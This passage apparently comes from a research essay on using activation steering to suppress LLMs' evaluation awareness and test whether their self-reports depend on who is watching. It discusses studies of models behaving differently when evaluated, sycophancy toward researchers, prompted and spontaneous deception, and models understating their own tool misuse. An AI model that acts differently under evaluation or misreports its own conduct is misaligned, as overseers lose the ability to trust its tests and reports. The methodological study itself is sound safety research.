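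The scoring method also affected the conclusion. When three people rated the models' free-form answers, steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct statements to mistaken users by 17 percentage points and did no measurable harm when the user was right. Steering made almost no difference in Qwen.

A self-report test can borrow this design by including opposite versions of the same claim, such as "I admit my mistakes" and "I hide my mistakes". If steering lowers the model's ratings of both, the model is rejecting statements in general. If steering lowers the first rating and raises the second, general rejection doesn't explain the change, but a drift toward the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern. The strongly endorsed neutral statements are still needed to rule out that drift.

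### Separating recognition from refusal

A direction that represents being tested is especially likely to include other concepts, because people write differently about tests than about ordinary use. Text about assessment is more formal, and text about AI evaluation often concerns honesty or danger. Anthropic gives an example of a vector that mixes awareness with ethical behaviour. Subtracting such a vector could change the model's answers directly.

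*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* provides the clearest measurement of this kind of overlap. The study intervened on individual neurons, the smallest units inside a layer, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. The researchers identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in a model's reasoning that mentioned a test and sentences that didn't. While the model wrote, they held these neurons at their average level for the sentences that didn't mention a test. Doing this to 5,000 neurons reduced the share of responses that mentioned testing from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%.

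In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the intervention also made refusals of harmful requests less frequent. This may not be only because the model stopped thinking it was being tested, since refusals fell even on questions where it mentioned a test neither with the intervention nor without it. On those questions, holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons fixed lowered it only to 54.5%.

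The researchers then repeated the intervention but protected refusal. They had a separate direction *r* for refusal, taken from the difference between responses that refused and responses that complied. If the intervention changed a layer's output by Δ, they removed the part of the change that lay along *r*:

protected change = Δ − (Δ · *r*) × *r*

This left mentions of testing about as rare as before but brought back roughly half of the lost refusals. Depending on the number of neurons, 48–57% of the drop in refusals came from the refusal component and at most 4–10% came from the missing text about tests. The remaining 39–47% is an upper limit on the contribution of unverbalized awareness, because other internal changes could explain some of it.

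In this one model, about half of the apparent effect of awareness was therefore a direct effect on refusal. The same correction would work for self-reports. A researcher could build directions for modesty, formality and honesty from prompts that don't mention tests, and protect them during suppression. If the drop in agreeableness disappeared, suppressing the evaluation-awareness direction had probably lowered the rating directly.

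This control covers only the concepts the researcher has thought of, and a single direction rarely captures everything a model represents about a concept. The control can also hide a real audience effect. If recognising a test makes a model more formal, and the formality makes it describe itself more favourably, protecting formality would keep that effect out of the results.

Another concept bundled into the steering direction is evaluation in general, which is harder to protect. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) steered Qwen3-32B toward evaluation awareness with the vector from Hua and colleagues. At a high strength, a few responses mentioned evaluation because the model had concluded that its task was to administer one. Steering had introduced the topic without determining whether the model was the evaluator or the one being evaluated. A model that rates its own agreeableness is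 also carrying out an evaluation, so suppressing the topic might interfere with the act of rating as well as with the sense of being judged. No study appears to have checked this.

### Eagerness to please researchers

Suppressing a model's sense of being tested could also suppress other concepts represented with it. Losing eagerness to please would undermine a self-report test the most, because the effect would look so much like that of no longer sensing an audience. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that sycophancy is closely tied to evaluation awareness. Some models behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and researchers often attribute this to scheming, in which a model hides its goals so that nobody changes them. Baek and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be responding to what AI researchers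 seem to expect.

They tested this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model programming questions with a paragraph written in the style of either an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, or an ordinary user. They instructed the model to include Python type hints if it suspected an evaluation. They then scored how accurately the type hints separated the two styles and treated that score as a measure of evaluation awareness.

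They then steered with two sets of SAE features. One was meant to capture sycophancy, including thoughts about what evaluators want and how they will rate an answer. The other was meant to capture scheming, including thoughts about getting caught. Both sets raised the measure of evaluation awareness by similar amounts, so the experiment could not distinguish between the two explanations.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers chose the features using example sentences such as "I'm hoping for a high score from the evaluator" for sycophancy and "If discovered, I might be shut down or replaced" for scheming. Many sentences in both sets imply that someone is assessing the model, so the features may share that idea. The paper reports no comparison with unrelated features at the same strength. Some steered conditions gave no usable result because more than a tenth of the code was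 invalid, which shows that the steering was strong enough to damage the model's output.

In a second experiment, which didn't depend on steering, Baek and colleagues trained four models on examples of sycophantic answers. All four became better at separating the two styles, three of them significantly. This supports a link between sycophancy and sensitivity to signs of evaluation, though the link could come from something more general, such as closer attention to who wrote the prompt.

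If evaluation awareness and sycophancy overlap inside a model, suppressing evaluation awareness could also make the model less eager to please anyone. For example, a model might rate its agreeableness at 4.7 for both evaluators and users, so its self-report doesn't depend on the audience. Suppression might still lower that rating to 3.9 by weakening the model's sycophancy in general, and a researcher would then report an audience effect that doesn't exist.

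Researchers can check for this by applying the same steering when the model has little sense of being tested. For example, a user planning a holiday with the model might ask in passing how patient it considers itself. If suppression lowers that answer as much as it lowers the questionnaire rating, it has probably changed something other than the sense of being tested. Researchers can also measure whether the steered model gives way less often when users disagree with it on unrelated questions.

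Neither check is conclusive. A model's sense of being tested may be active whenever anyone asks about its character, even in the middle of a conversation about holidays, so a drop there could still be a real effect of suppression. A direction could also reduce one kind of sycophancy without affecting another. Baek and colleagues compared a model's activity when it thought its conversations were monitored and when it thought they were private. Features for ratings and scores differed more than features for performing to an audience (0.03 against 0.01), but the ratings figures had standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03, so the difference could be noise. If it is real, aiming for a high score and aiming to make a good impression are partly separate in the model, and testing one would not settle the question for the other.

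### Swapping one listener for another

A direction that subtracts "real user" from "AI evaluator" has a user at its other end. Steering away from the evaluator therefore also steers toward the user. If *e*, *u* and *n* are a model's average activations with an evaluator, with a user, and with no reader at all, then:

*e* − *u* = (*e* − *n*) − (*u* − *n*)

Subtracting this direction removes the effect of an evaluator's presence and adds the effect of a user's. Users are also an audience, and they may influence the model's answers more than evaluators do, since developers train models largely on what users prefer. Suppression could therefore change the answers of a model that never adjusted them for evaluators, because the model would now be adjusting them to please users.

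Suppressing the sense of being tested made Claude Opus 4.5 less forceful with users who believed impossible things. This might be because the model had a stronger sense of talking to a real person, but random features sometimes had equally large effects.

There is better evidence that models treat "a real user is here" and "this is not a test" as different ideas. The organism in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* marks its answers when it recognises an evaluation. It still marked 98.3% of its answers to exam questions when the prompt described a deployment, but almost none when the prompt denied that there was an evaluation. Baek and colleagues told several models that they were helping a real user and that the conversation was not a test. When asked afterwards, the models still classified between 15% and 55% of the conversations as evaluations, depending on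 the model and the writing style. Adding a user may therefore give the model a second audience without removing the examiner.

The obvious control is to build three directions instead of one. The "no reader" prompts might say that a program will delete the output before anyone can see it. Each kind of model should then give a different pattern:

| How the model describes itself | From evaluator to user | From evaluator to no reader | From user to no reader |
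|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters itself for evaluators only | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Flatters itself for users only | Rises | No change | Falls |
| Flatters itself equally for both | No change | Falls | Falls |
| Describes itself the same way to everyone | No change | No change | No change |

The usual contrast, in the first column, doesn't distinguish the last two models, and it shows a rise for the second model that a researcher could misread as modesty toward evaluators. No two rows match across all three contrasts.

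The "no reader" condition is the weak point, because nearly all of an assistant's later training consists of conversations with someone. A prompt without a reader may be so unusual that it suggests an experiment, and steering toward it might move the model away from its role as an assistant. A change in self-description could then come from the loss of that role. Testing several versions, such as an unread log file, a private notebook and an automated process, would show whether the result depends on one odd scenario, but not what an assistant is like when nobody is there, if that question has an answer.

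### Being told about a test and working it out

Most contrastive pairs tell the model who its audience is, but in ordinary testing the model has to infer this from the form of the questions. A direction built from these pairs may represent the explicit statement and the behavior it seems to call for, and have little to do with the model's own suspicion that it is being tested.

Steering could create a false shift when the questionnaire comes with instructions. Suppose the prompt begins, "The following is a psychological assessment. Please answer carefully." Subtracting a direction built from similar sentences might make the model disregard these instructions, much as if the researcher had deleted them from the prompt. The rating could then change because the model was no longer following an instruction, even if steering had not changed whether it recognised the items as a test.

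The model organism with the marker gives some evidence that representing a stated context differs from recognizing an evaluation by inference. Four directions were built from prompts that stated the context outright. When the organism had not been told whether it was being evaluated, these directions predicted which answers it would mark about as well as guessing, with median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. On real conversations, all four did worse than chance, while a direction built from the original model's own written suspicions reached an AUROC of 0.79. However, that direction did no better than the other four on two sets of prompts designed to study evaluation awareness, so it had not captured inferred recognition in general either.

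Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, examined the same distinction more closely by comparing two ways of getting Llama 3.1 70B to deceive. The prompt either told the model to deceive (instructed) or only gave it a reason to (spontaneous). In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory and is told that reporting an injury will lead to heavy fines. A user then asks whether the injury happened.

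Directions taken from the model's responses in the two settings had cosines of 0.52 for fabrication (inventing facts) and 0.44 for omission (leaving them out), when chance would give about 0.01. So the two kinds of deception have something in common inside the model, but each also has a large part of its own. Luikham then tested how well each kind could detect and control the other:

| Source of the direction | Accuracy in detecting the other kind of deception | Spontaneous fabrications that became honest under steering |
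|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | 89% | 97% |
| Spontaneous deception | 98% | 86% |
| Random | – | 35% |

The detector trained on spontaneous deception worked better than the one trained on instructed deception, and the gap widened when the detectors also had to distinguish between kinds of deception. The detector trained on spontaneous examples still classified about 95% of the instructed responses correctly, but the one trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. In steering, the direction from instructed deception suppressed spontaneous fabrication more strongly, while the two directions suppressed spontaneous omission about equally well.

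The percentages in the last column are based on few scenarios. The 97% and 86% would fit 28 and 25 out of 29, so the difference between them may be chance, but both are too far from 35% for chance to explain that gap. The figure for random directions also calls for caution, because Luikham chose scenarios in which the model had fabricated an answer the first time. Some of its answers would probably have been more honest on a second attempt even without steering. Similarly, a researcher who tested suppression only on the most flattering self-reports would see a drop even if suppression had no effect.

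If recognising a test works in a similar way, a direction built from announcements could suppress a model's own suspicions well even if it detected them poorly. The direction might also be too strong. When Luikham added the directions instead of subtracting them, the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts rose from 6 to 85 out of 100 with the instructed direction, and to 46 with the spontaneous one. A direction built from announcements may similarly push a model further than its own inferences would, and the change in its self-report would then exaggerate the effect of ordinary testing.

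The parallel is loose because deceiving is an action, while recognising a test is an inference. The study also covers only one model, and a second language model wrote the scenarios and a third scored them. The study is a reason to test both kinds of direction, but we can't predict the result from it.

To build a direction from inferred recognition, an experimenter needs prompts that never mention a test but that the model sometimes takes for one. The paragraphs by Baek and colleagues are one source, since those in a researcher's style made models 13 to 27 percentage points more likely to classify a conversation as an evaluation. The experimenter would then suppress the announced and inferred directions separately, using a questionnaire with no introduction. If suppressing each direction lowered the rating, the wording of an announcement would be unlikely to explain the drop.

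But a direction built from those paragraphs would also capture technical vocabulary and formality, which brings back the problem of bundled concepts. One built from the model's written suspicions would miss the cases where it recognised a test but didn't mention it. Some recognition may also form while the model is writing, since Baek and colleagues found that models that reason before answering identified evaluations 9 to 31 percentage points more often than versions that don't. A direction measured at the end of the prompt would miss this later recognition.

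## How to read a shift, or its absence

A fall in a steered model's self-ratings has many possible explanations. A researcher can test several of them in one experiment by separately varying the audience named in the prompt and the way the model is steered. This is a proposed design, and no published study appears to have used it on self-reports.

### Crossing the audience with the steering

In half of the prompts, the researcher tells the model that evaluators will read and judge its answers. In the other half, the researcher tells it that the answers are private. With each statement, the researcher asks the same questions without steering, while suppressing an evaluation-awareness direction, and while steering with control directions that disturb unrelated text as much as the suppression does. This gives six conditions.

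A model that describes itself more favourably to evaluators should answer the two audiences differently when nobody steers it. Suppression should shrink that gap, mostly by lowering the answers meant for evaluators, while a control direction should leave it roughly as it was. With invented agreeableness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, the result might look like this:

| Stated audience | No steering | Suppression | Control direction |
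|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 4.60 | 4.15 | 4.50 |
| Private | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.05 |
| Gap | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

What matters most is how far suppression shrinks the gap, beyond what a control direction does. Suppression shrinks it by 0.45 and the control by 0.05, so the net effect is 0.40:

net effect = (0.50 − 0.05) − (0.50 − 0.45) = 0.40

The unsteered gap cancels out of this calculation, which leaves the gap under the control minus the gap under suppression. The researcher still needs the unsteered answers to check whether there was a gap to shrink.

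The private ratings also matter, because the gap can close for reasons other than an audience effect. If suppression moved every answer nine tenths of the way to the middle of the scale, the two ratings would be 3.16 and 3.11. The gap would again be 0.05, but only because the model had almost stopped giving informative answers. The gap would also close if suppression made the private answers more flattering, raising their rating to 4.55 while the evaluator rating stayed at 4.60. In the example, the private rating stays at 4.10 and the evaluator rating falls to nearly the same value, as expected from an audience effect. A small fall in the private rating would also be compatible with an audience effect, since a questionnaire looks like a test whatever the prompt says about privacy.

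If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs, 100 runs per condition would give the net effect a standard error of 0.10, and chance would be unlikely to explain an effect of 0.40. But Chupilkin (2026), who also ran each condition of a survey experiment 100 times in *Hidden Topics*, points out that such runs are repeated draws from one model with one prompt, not 100 separate respondents. More runs make the estimate for that prompt more precise, but they don't show that another prompt would give the same result. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with several directions and several wordings of each audience statement.

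The evaluator statement should say that the readers will judge the answers, because in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, models varied their vocabulary more when the prompt described researchers evaluating them than when it described researchers who were only an audience. That experiment also had a separate condition for monitoring by an automated system, so a "private" prompt that mentions a program processing the answers may not count as private.

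### When both ratings fall

Now suppose that suppression gave 4.10 for evaluators and 3.60 in private, with the other four ratings unchanged. Both ratings have fallen by 0.50, so the gap is still 0.50 and the net effect is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05. To a researcher who had tested only the evaluator condition, the fall of 0.50 would look like stronger evidence of an audience effect than the 0.45 in the first example.

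If suppression lowers the model's self-ratings equally for both stated audiences, the difference in audience can't explain the drop. Suppression may have made the model less eager to please anyone, or it may have directly changed how the model rates itself.

An audience effect could produce this pattern only in the unusual case where the model responds separately to the prompt's statement about evaluators and to the questionnaire's resemblance to a test, and suppression removes only the second response. This seems unlikely if the suppressed direction was built from prompts that state the audience, because suppressing it should affect the response to the statement first. It is more plausible if the direction was built from the model's own suspicions. Asking the same question in passing during an ordinary conversation would help show whether this is happening.

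### Items with more at stake

If a model's answers depend on an evaluator's approval, suppression should most affect the items where approval is most at stake. For example, "I care about other people's feelings" should shift more than "I prefer short sentences". The researcher could have people or other models rate each item's desirability beforehand, as Okada and colleagues did when they matched pairs of statements. A net effect of 0.60 on the most desirable items and 0.10 on the nearly neutral ones would support the audience explanation better than an effect of 0.40 on every item.

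A drift toward the middle of the scale would also change the most flattering ratings the most, so the fair comparison is between items that start at about the same rating but differ in desirability.

Different evaluators want different answers. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), seven models answered questionnaires on the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) in two settings, a job application and a forensic evaluation. Most models lowered their scores when the prompt implied a reason to look good and raised them when it implied a reason to look bad, but the size and consistency of the changes varied between traits and models. An experimenter could therefore describe an evaluator who wants ruthless negotiators. If the unsteered model then rated itself less agreeable than it did in private, suppressing its sense of being tested should raise the rating. A direction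 that only makes models sound modest would be unlikely to have that effect.

### Facts that should stay the same

Suppressing the model's sense of being tested should not change its self-reports when no answer is more flattering than another, such as its rating of the statement "I often use lists."

Chupilkin's experiment has a similar safeguard. Chupilkin gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 a list of four statements, two true and two false, and asked only how many they agreed with. Other runs included a fifth, sensitive statement. If the average count rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the model presumably agreed with the extra statement in about 30% of runs, although it never had to say so openly. As a placebo, Chupilkin added "The Sun rises in the West", which did not change any model's count, so the models were not just giving higher numbers for longer lists.

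The neutral facts in a suppression experiment should be ones the model is unsure about, because obvious facts would be a weak test of steering.

The list method also complements suppression, because it reduces the pressure for approval in a different way. When asked directly, Sonnet 4.5 never agreed that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified", but its counts rose when any of these statements was added to the list. Chupilkin interprets this as hidden approval. The model could also be treating "can sometimes be justified" as a weak, technically correct claim when it counts true statements, whereas a direct question triggers a trained refusal to endorse torture.

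By contrast, Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no hidden admissions when it used a list experiment on models' reports of their own conduct. They describe the experiment as large enough to have detected an effect where direct self-reports failed. The results may differ because the earlier one concerns opinions about policy, while this one concerns the model itself. This result is therefore more relevant to self-reports, and it gives some reason to expect that making an answer deniable will not be enough to change it.

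### Whether suppressed answers are more accurate

If a model describes itself too favorably to evaluators, the answers it gives while its sense of being tested is suppressed should match its behavior in ordinary use better than its unsteered answers do. Self-reports generally predict behavior poorly, so the researcher has to measure any improvement carefully.

Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of behavioural tests, each covering many situations. In the sycophancy set, for instance, each situation was an exam subject, and they measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each situation and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

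With only a description of the situation, the average correlation was 0.04. Showing the model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When the researchers showed the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.28, and with other models' predictions about themselves it was 0.35. The models seem to have known something about how AI assistants behave but almost nothing specific to themselves.

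Asking about "you" did change the level of the answers. On the tests where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Suppression might remove some of this favourable bias without giving the model any better idea of its own habits. In an invented example, a model gives in to mistaken users in 10%, 30% and 50% of conversations on three subjects:

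| | Law | History | Physics | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 10% | 30% | 50% | – |
| Unsteered prediction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30 points |
| Suppressed prediction | 30% | 30% | 30% | 13 points |

The suppressed predictions are closer on average, but they don't show which subject is the problem. The researcher should therefore report both the average error and the correlation, and compare them with those for the answers to the question about AI agents in general. If the suppressed self-report is no better than that generic answer, suppression has removed a bias without revealing anything specific to the model.

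### Combining self-reports with conduct

Suppression can change a model's behavior as well as its self-reports, as it did in Anthropic's staged scenarios, so the researcher should measure both under all six conditions. Suppose the model rates itself higher on "I admit my mistakes" when the prompt mentions evaluators than it does in private, and suppression removes the difference. If the model actually admits 80% of its mistakes in every condition, only its self-description depends on the audience. But if it admits 90% when the prompt mentions evaluators and 70% in private, and suppression lowers the 90% to 71%, the higher rating reflects a real difference in its behavior.

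| Self-reports under suppression | Conduct under suppression | Likeliest explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap shrinks much more than under the control | No change | The model presents itself differently to evaluators | The conduct test may be too insensitive |
| Gap shrinks much more than under the control | Gap shrinks too | The disposition itself depends on the audience | The direction may change both directly |
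| Gap shrinks about as much as under the control | Any result | Steering disturbs the model | The disturbance may hide a small audience effect |
| Both ratings fall and the gap stays | Any result | Something besides the audience, such as less eagerness to please | The direction may miss the stated audience |
| No change | Gap shrinks | The self-report misses a disposition that depends on the audience | The questionnaire may be easier to recognise as a test |
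| No change | No change | Stable self-description, or failed suppression | Both predict the same result |

If a model's self-reports shift but its conduct doesn't, the result most closely matches impression management, though it doesn't show that the model aims to impress anyone. This reading depends on a conduct test that can detect a change. If the test is so easy that the model admits every mistake with or without the suppression, the researcher could wrongly conclude that only the self-reports had shifted.

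When both the self-report and the behavior shift, each self-report may be accurate in its own condition. However, neither the score nor the good conduct will necessarily carry over from testing to ordinary use.

The main rival explanation for a joint shift is that the steering direction acts on both measures directly, without going through the sense of being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* found such a direct effect on refusals. Comparing the two audiences only partly rules this out, because a direct effect would usually change the private answers too, but might not if they were already as low as they could go.

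### Why nothing may change

A model that answers 4.60 under all six conditions might have a stable self-description. That description could be accurate, or it could be a favourable self-image that training fixed, analogous to self-deceptive enhancement. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the model's answers with its conduct.

Blandfort and Pawar's data hint at such a fixed image. On a benchmark that measures whether models misuse tools under pressure, every model denied that it would ever do so. The models underestimated their own rates of misuse by an average of 32 percentage points, and estimating each model's rate from the average of the other models' self-reports gave a figure that was too low by the same amount. This uniform denial suggests that the models share a way of describing AI assistants, which they may have learned in training. But the researchers could not detect evaluation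 awareness, so the models might also have recognized an obvious test and responded to it in the same way.

Suppression may also have failed. Counting how often the model mentions being tested isn't enough to find out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%.

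An internal check is better if it also has a control. The neuron-level study used a separate probe to measure evaluation awareness on prompts the model had not yet begun to reason about. Holding fixed 30,000 neurons linked to mentions of testing lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while doing the same to 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. Without the control, a researcher would have credited suppression with an effect that random interference could largely produce. The most convincing check is still a version of the same model trained to describe itself differently to evaluators. If suppression changes that version's answers, a null result in the original model is much stronger evidence that its self-reports don't depend on the audience.

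Suppression that works elsewhere may fail on a questionnaire, as it largely did on exam questions in the model organism that marks its answers when it recognises an evaluation. Format alone can affect how often a model recognises a test. On a safety benchmark, the organism marked 1.5% of its answers to the original prompts and 18.9% of its answers to the multiple-choice version, although steering removed nearly all of those markers. The researcher can check for this problem by asking the model the same questions in conversation. If the net effect appears there but not in the questionnaire, the questionnaire format probably caused the model to keep recognising the test despite the suppression.

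Sometimes the prompt is the reason no shift appears. If the unsteered ratings are 4.60 for evaluators and 4.58 in private, suppression has almost no gap to shrink, much as Heidari and colleagues could hardly lower mentions of testing that were already near zero. The model may have ignored the statement about its audience. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a useful check for this. Either the user or a private grader received the model's answer, and the model chose between an option that earned points only if the user received the answer and one that earned a fixed number regardless. A model that keeps track of its reader should choose differently in the two cases. A character description can also override steering, as it did in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, so the prompt should not give the model a persona.

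Finally, the experiment may be too small. With a standard error of 0.10, an observed net effect of zero is still compatible with a true effect of nearly 0.20. A claim of stability should therefore include the largest audience effect that the data cannot rule out.

### Different models with the same answers

A more general difficulty would remain even with unlimited runs. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats it as a problem of identifiability, which asks whether the available evidence could ever single out one explanation. The argument runs as follows:

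1. An evaluator observes a model's behaviour in a limited set of interactions.
2. A model may vary its behaviour with any signal that is correlated with testing.
3. Two possible models can therefore behave identically throughout the evaluation and differently elsewhere.
4. Both would produce every possible set of test results with the same probability, so no way of scoring the results could tell them apart.

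The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the formal theorem assumes that such a pair exists. The argument matters in practice only if real systems can form such pairs. Santos-Grueiro illustrates the idea with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without falling into lava. Blue guardrails appear in all of the evaluation layouts but only half of the deployment ones. One agent always avoids lava, while another takes risky shortcuts when guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 evaluation episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

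Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama model to output one label when the system prompt said it was being evaluated and another when it said it was deployed. With the wording used in training, the model chose correctly every time on new requests. With reworded system prompts, it was correct in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It produced neither label in two thirds of the cases, and 959 of the 960 labels it did produce were the evaluation label. The experiment shows that a model can learn to switch its output in response to a cue, but this model had learned particular phrases rather than a general idea of being tested.

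Santos-Grueiro distinguishes two ways behaviour can depend on a test. In incidental dependence, the model has learned a regular feature of test settings and behaves differently when that feature is missing, as an agent might if it could only navigate by guardrails. In strategic dependence, the model uses such a feature to tell settings apart and pursue different objectives in them. The theorem covers both because they can look identical within an evaluation.

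A shift can show that a self-report depends on the audience without showing why. The dependence might be incidental, if the model learned from human questionnaires to give flattering answers whenever it sees a rating scale, or strategic, if it gives them because they serve some end with evaluators. Suppression could lower the rating in either case. The Dark Triad results, where models adjusted their scores to suit the incentive, look more strategic, but a model that imitated how people answer in job applications and forensic evaluations would do the same.

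The theorem applies to evidence from inputs and outputs alone. Santos-Grueiro suggests recording internal activations as well, since two models may reach the same answer by different computations. Suppression adds another kind of evidence by changing those activations. A model that flatters only evaluators and a model that flatters everyone might both answer 4.60 on an ordinary questionnaire, and successful suppression would distinguish them. But six conditions are a limited set. A third model might recognise evaluators through a signal that the suppressed direction misses, and disbelieve the prompt's statement that the answers are private. It would answer 4.60 in all six conditions, like the model that flatters everyone.

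How much this matters depends on how much of the signal survives. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit for the case where evaluation and deployment are equally likely:

*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*)

*V* is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any answer or set of answers. *I* is the information the model's signal carries about which setting it is in, measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. If suppression left the model with a signal that was right only 60% of the time, *I* would be about 0.02 and *V* could be at most about 0.20. On a five-point scale, the average ratings could still differ by up to 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 points, which is more than the unsteered gap in the invented example. The likely difference is much smaller, because only a model that jumped from one end of the scale to the other would reach that limit. But even if suppression has left the model barely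 able to recognise a test, an unchanged self-report doesn't rule out an audience effect.
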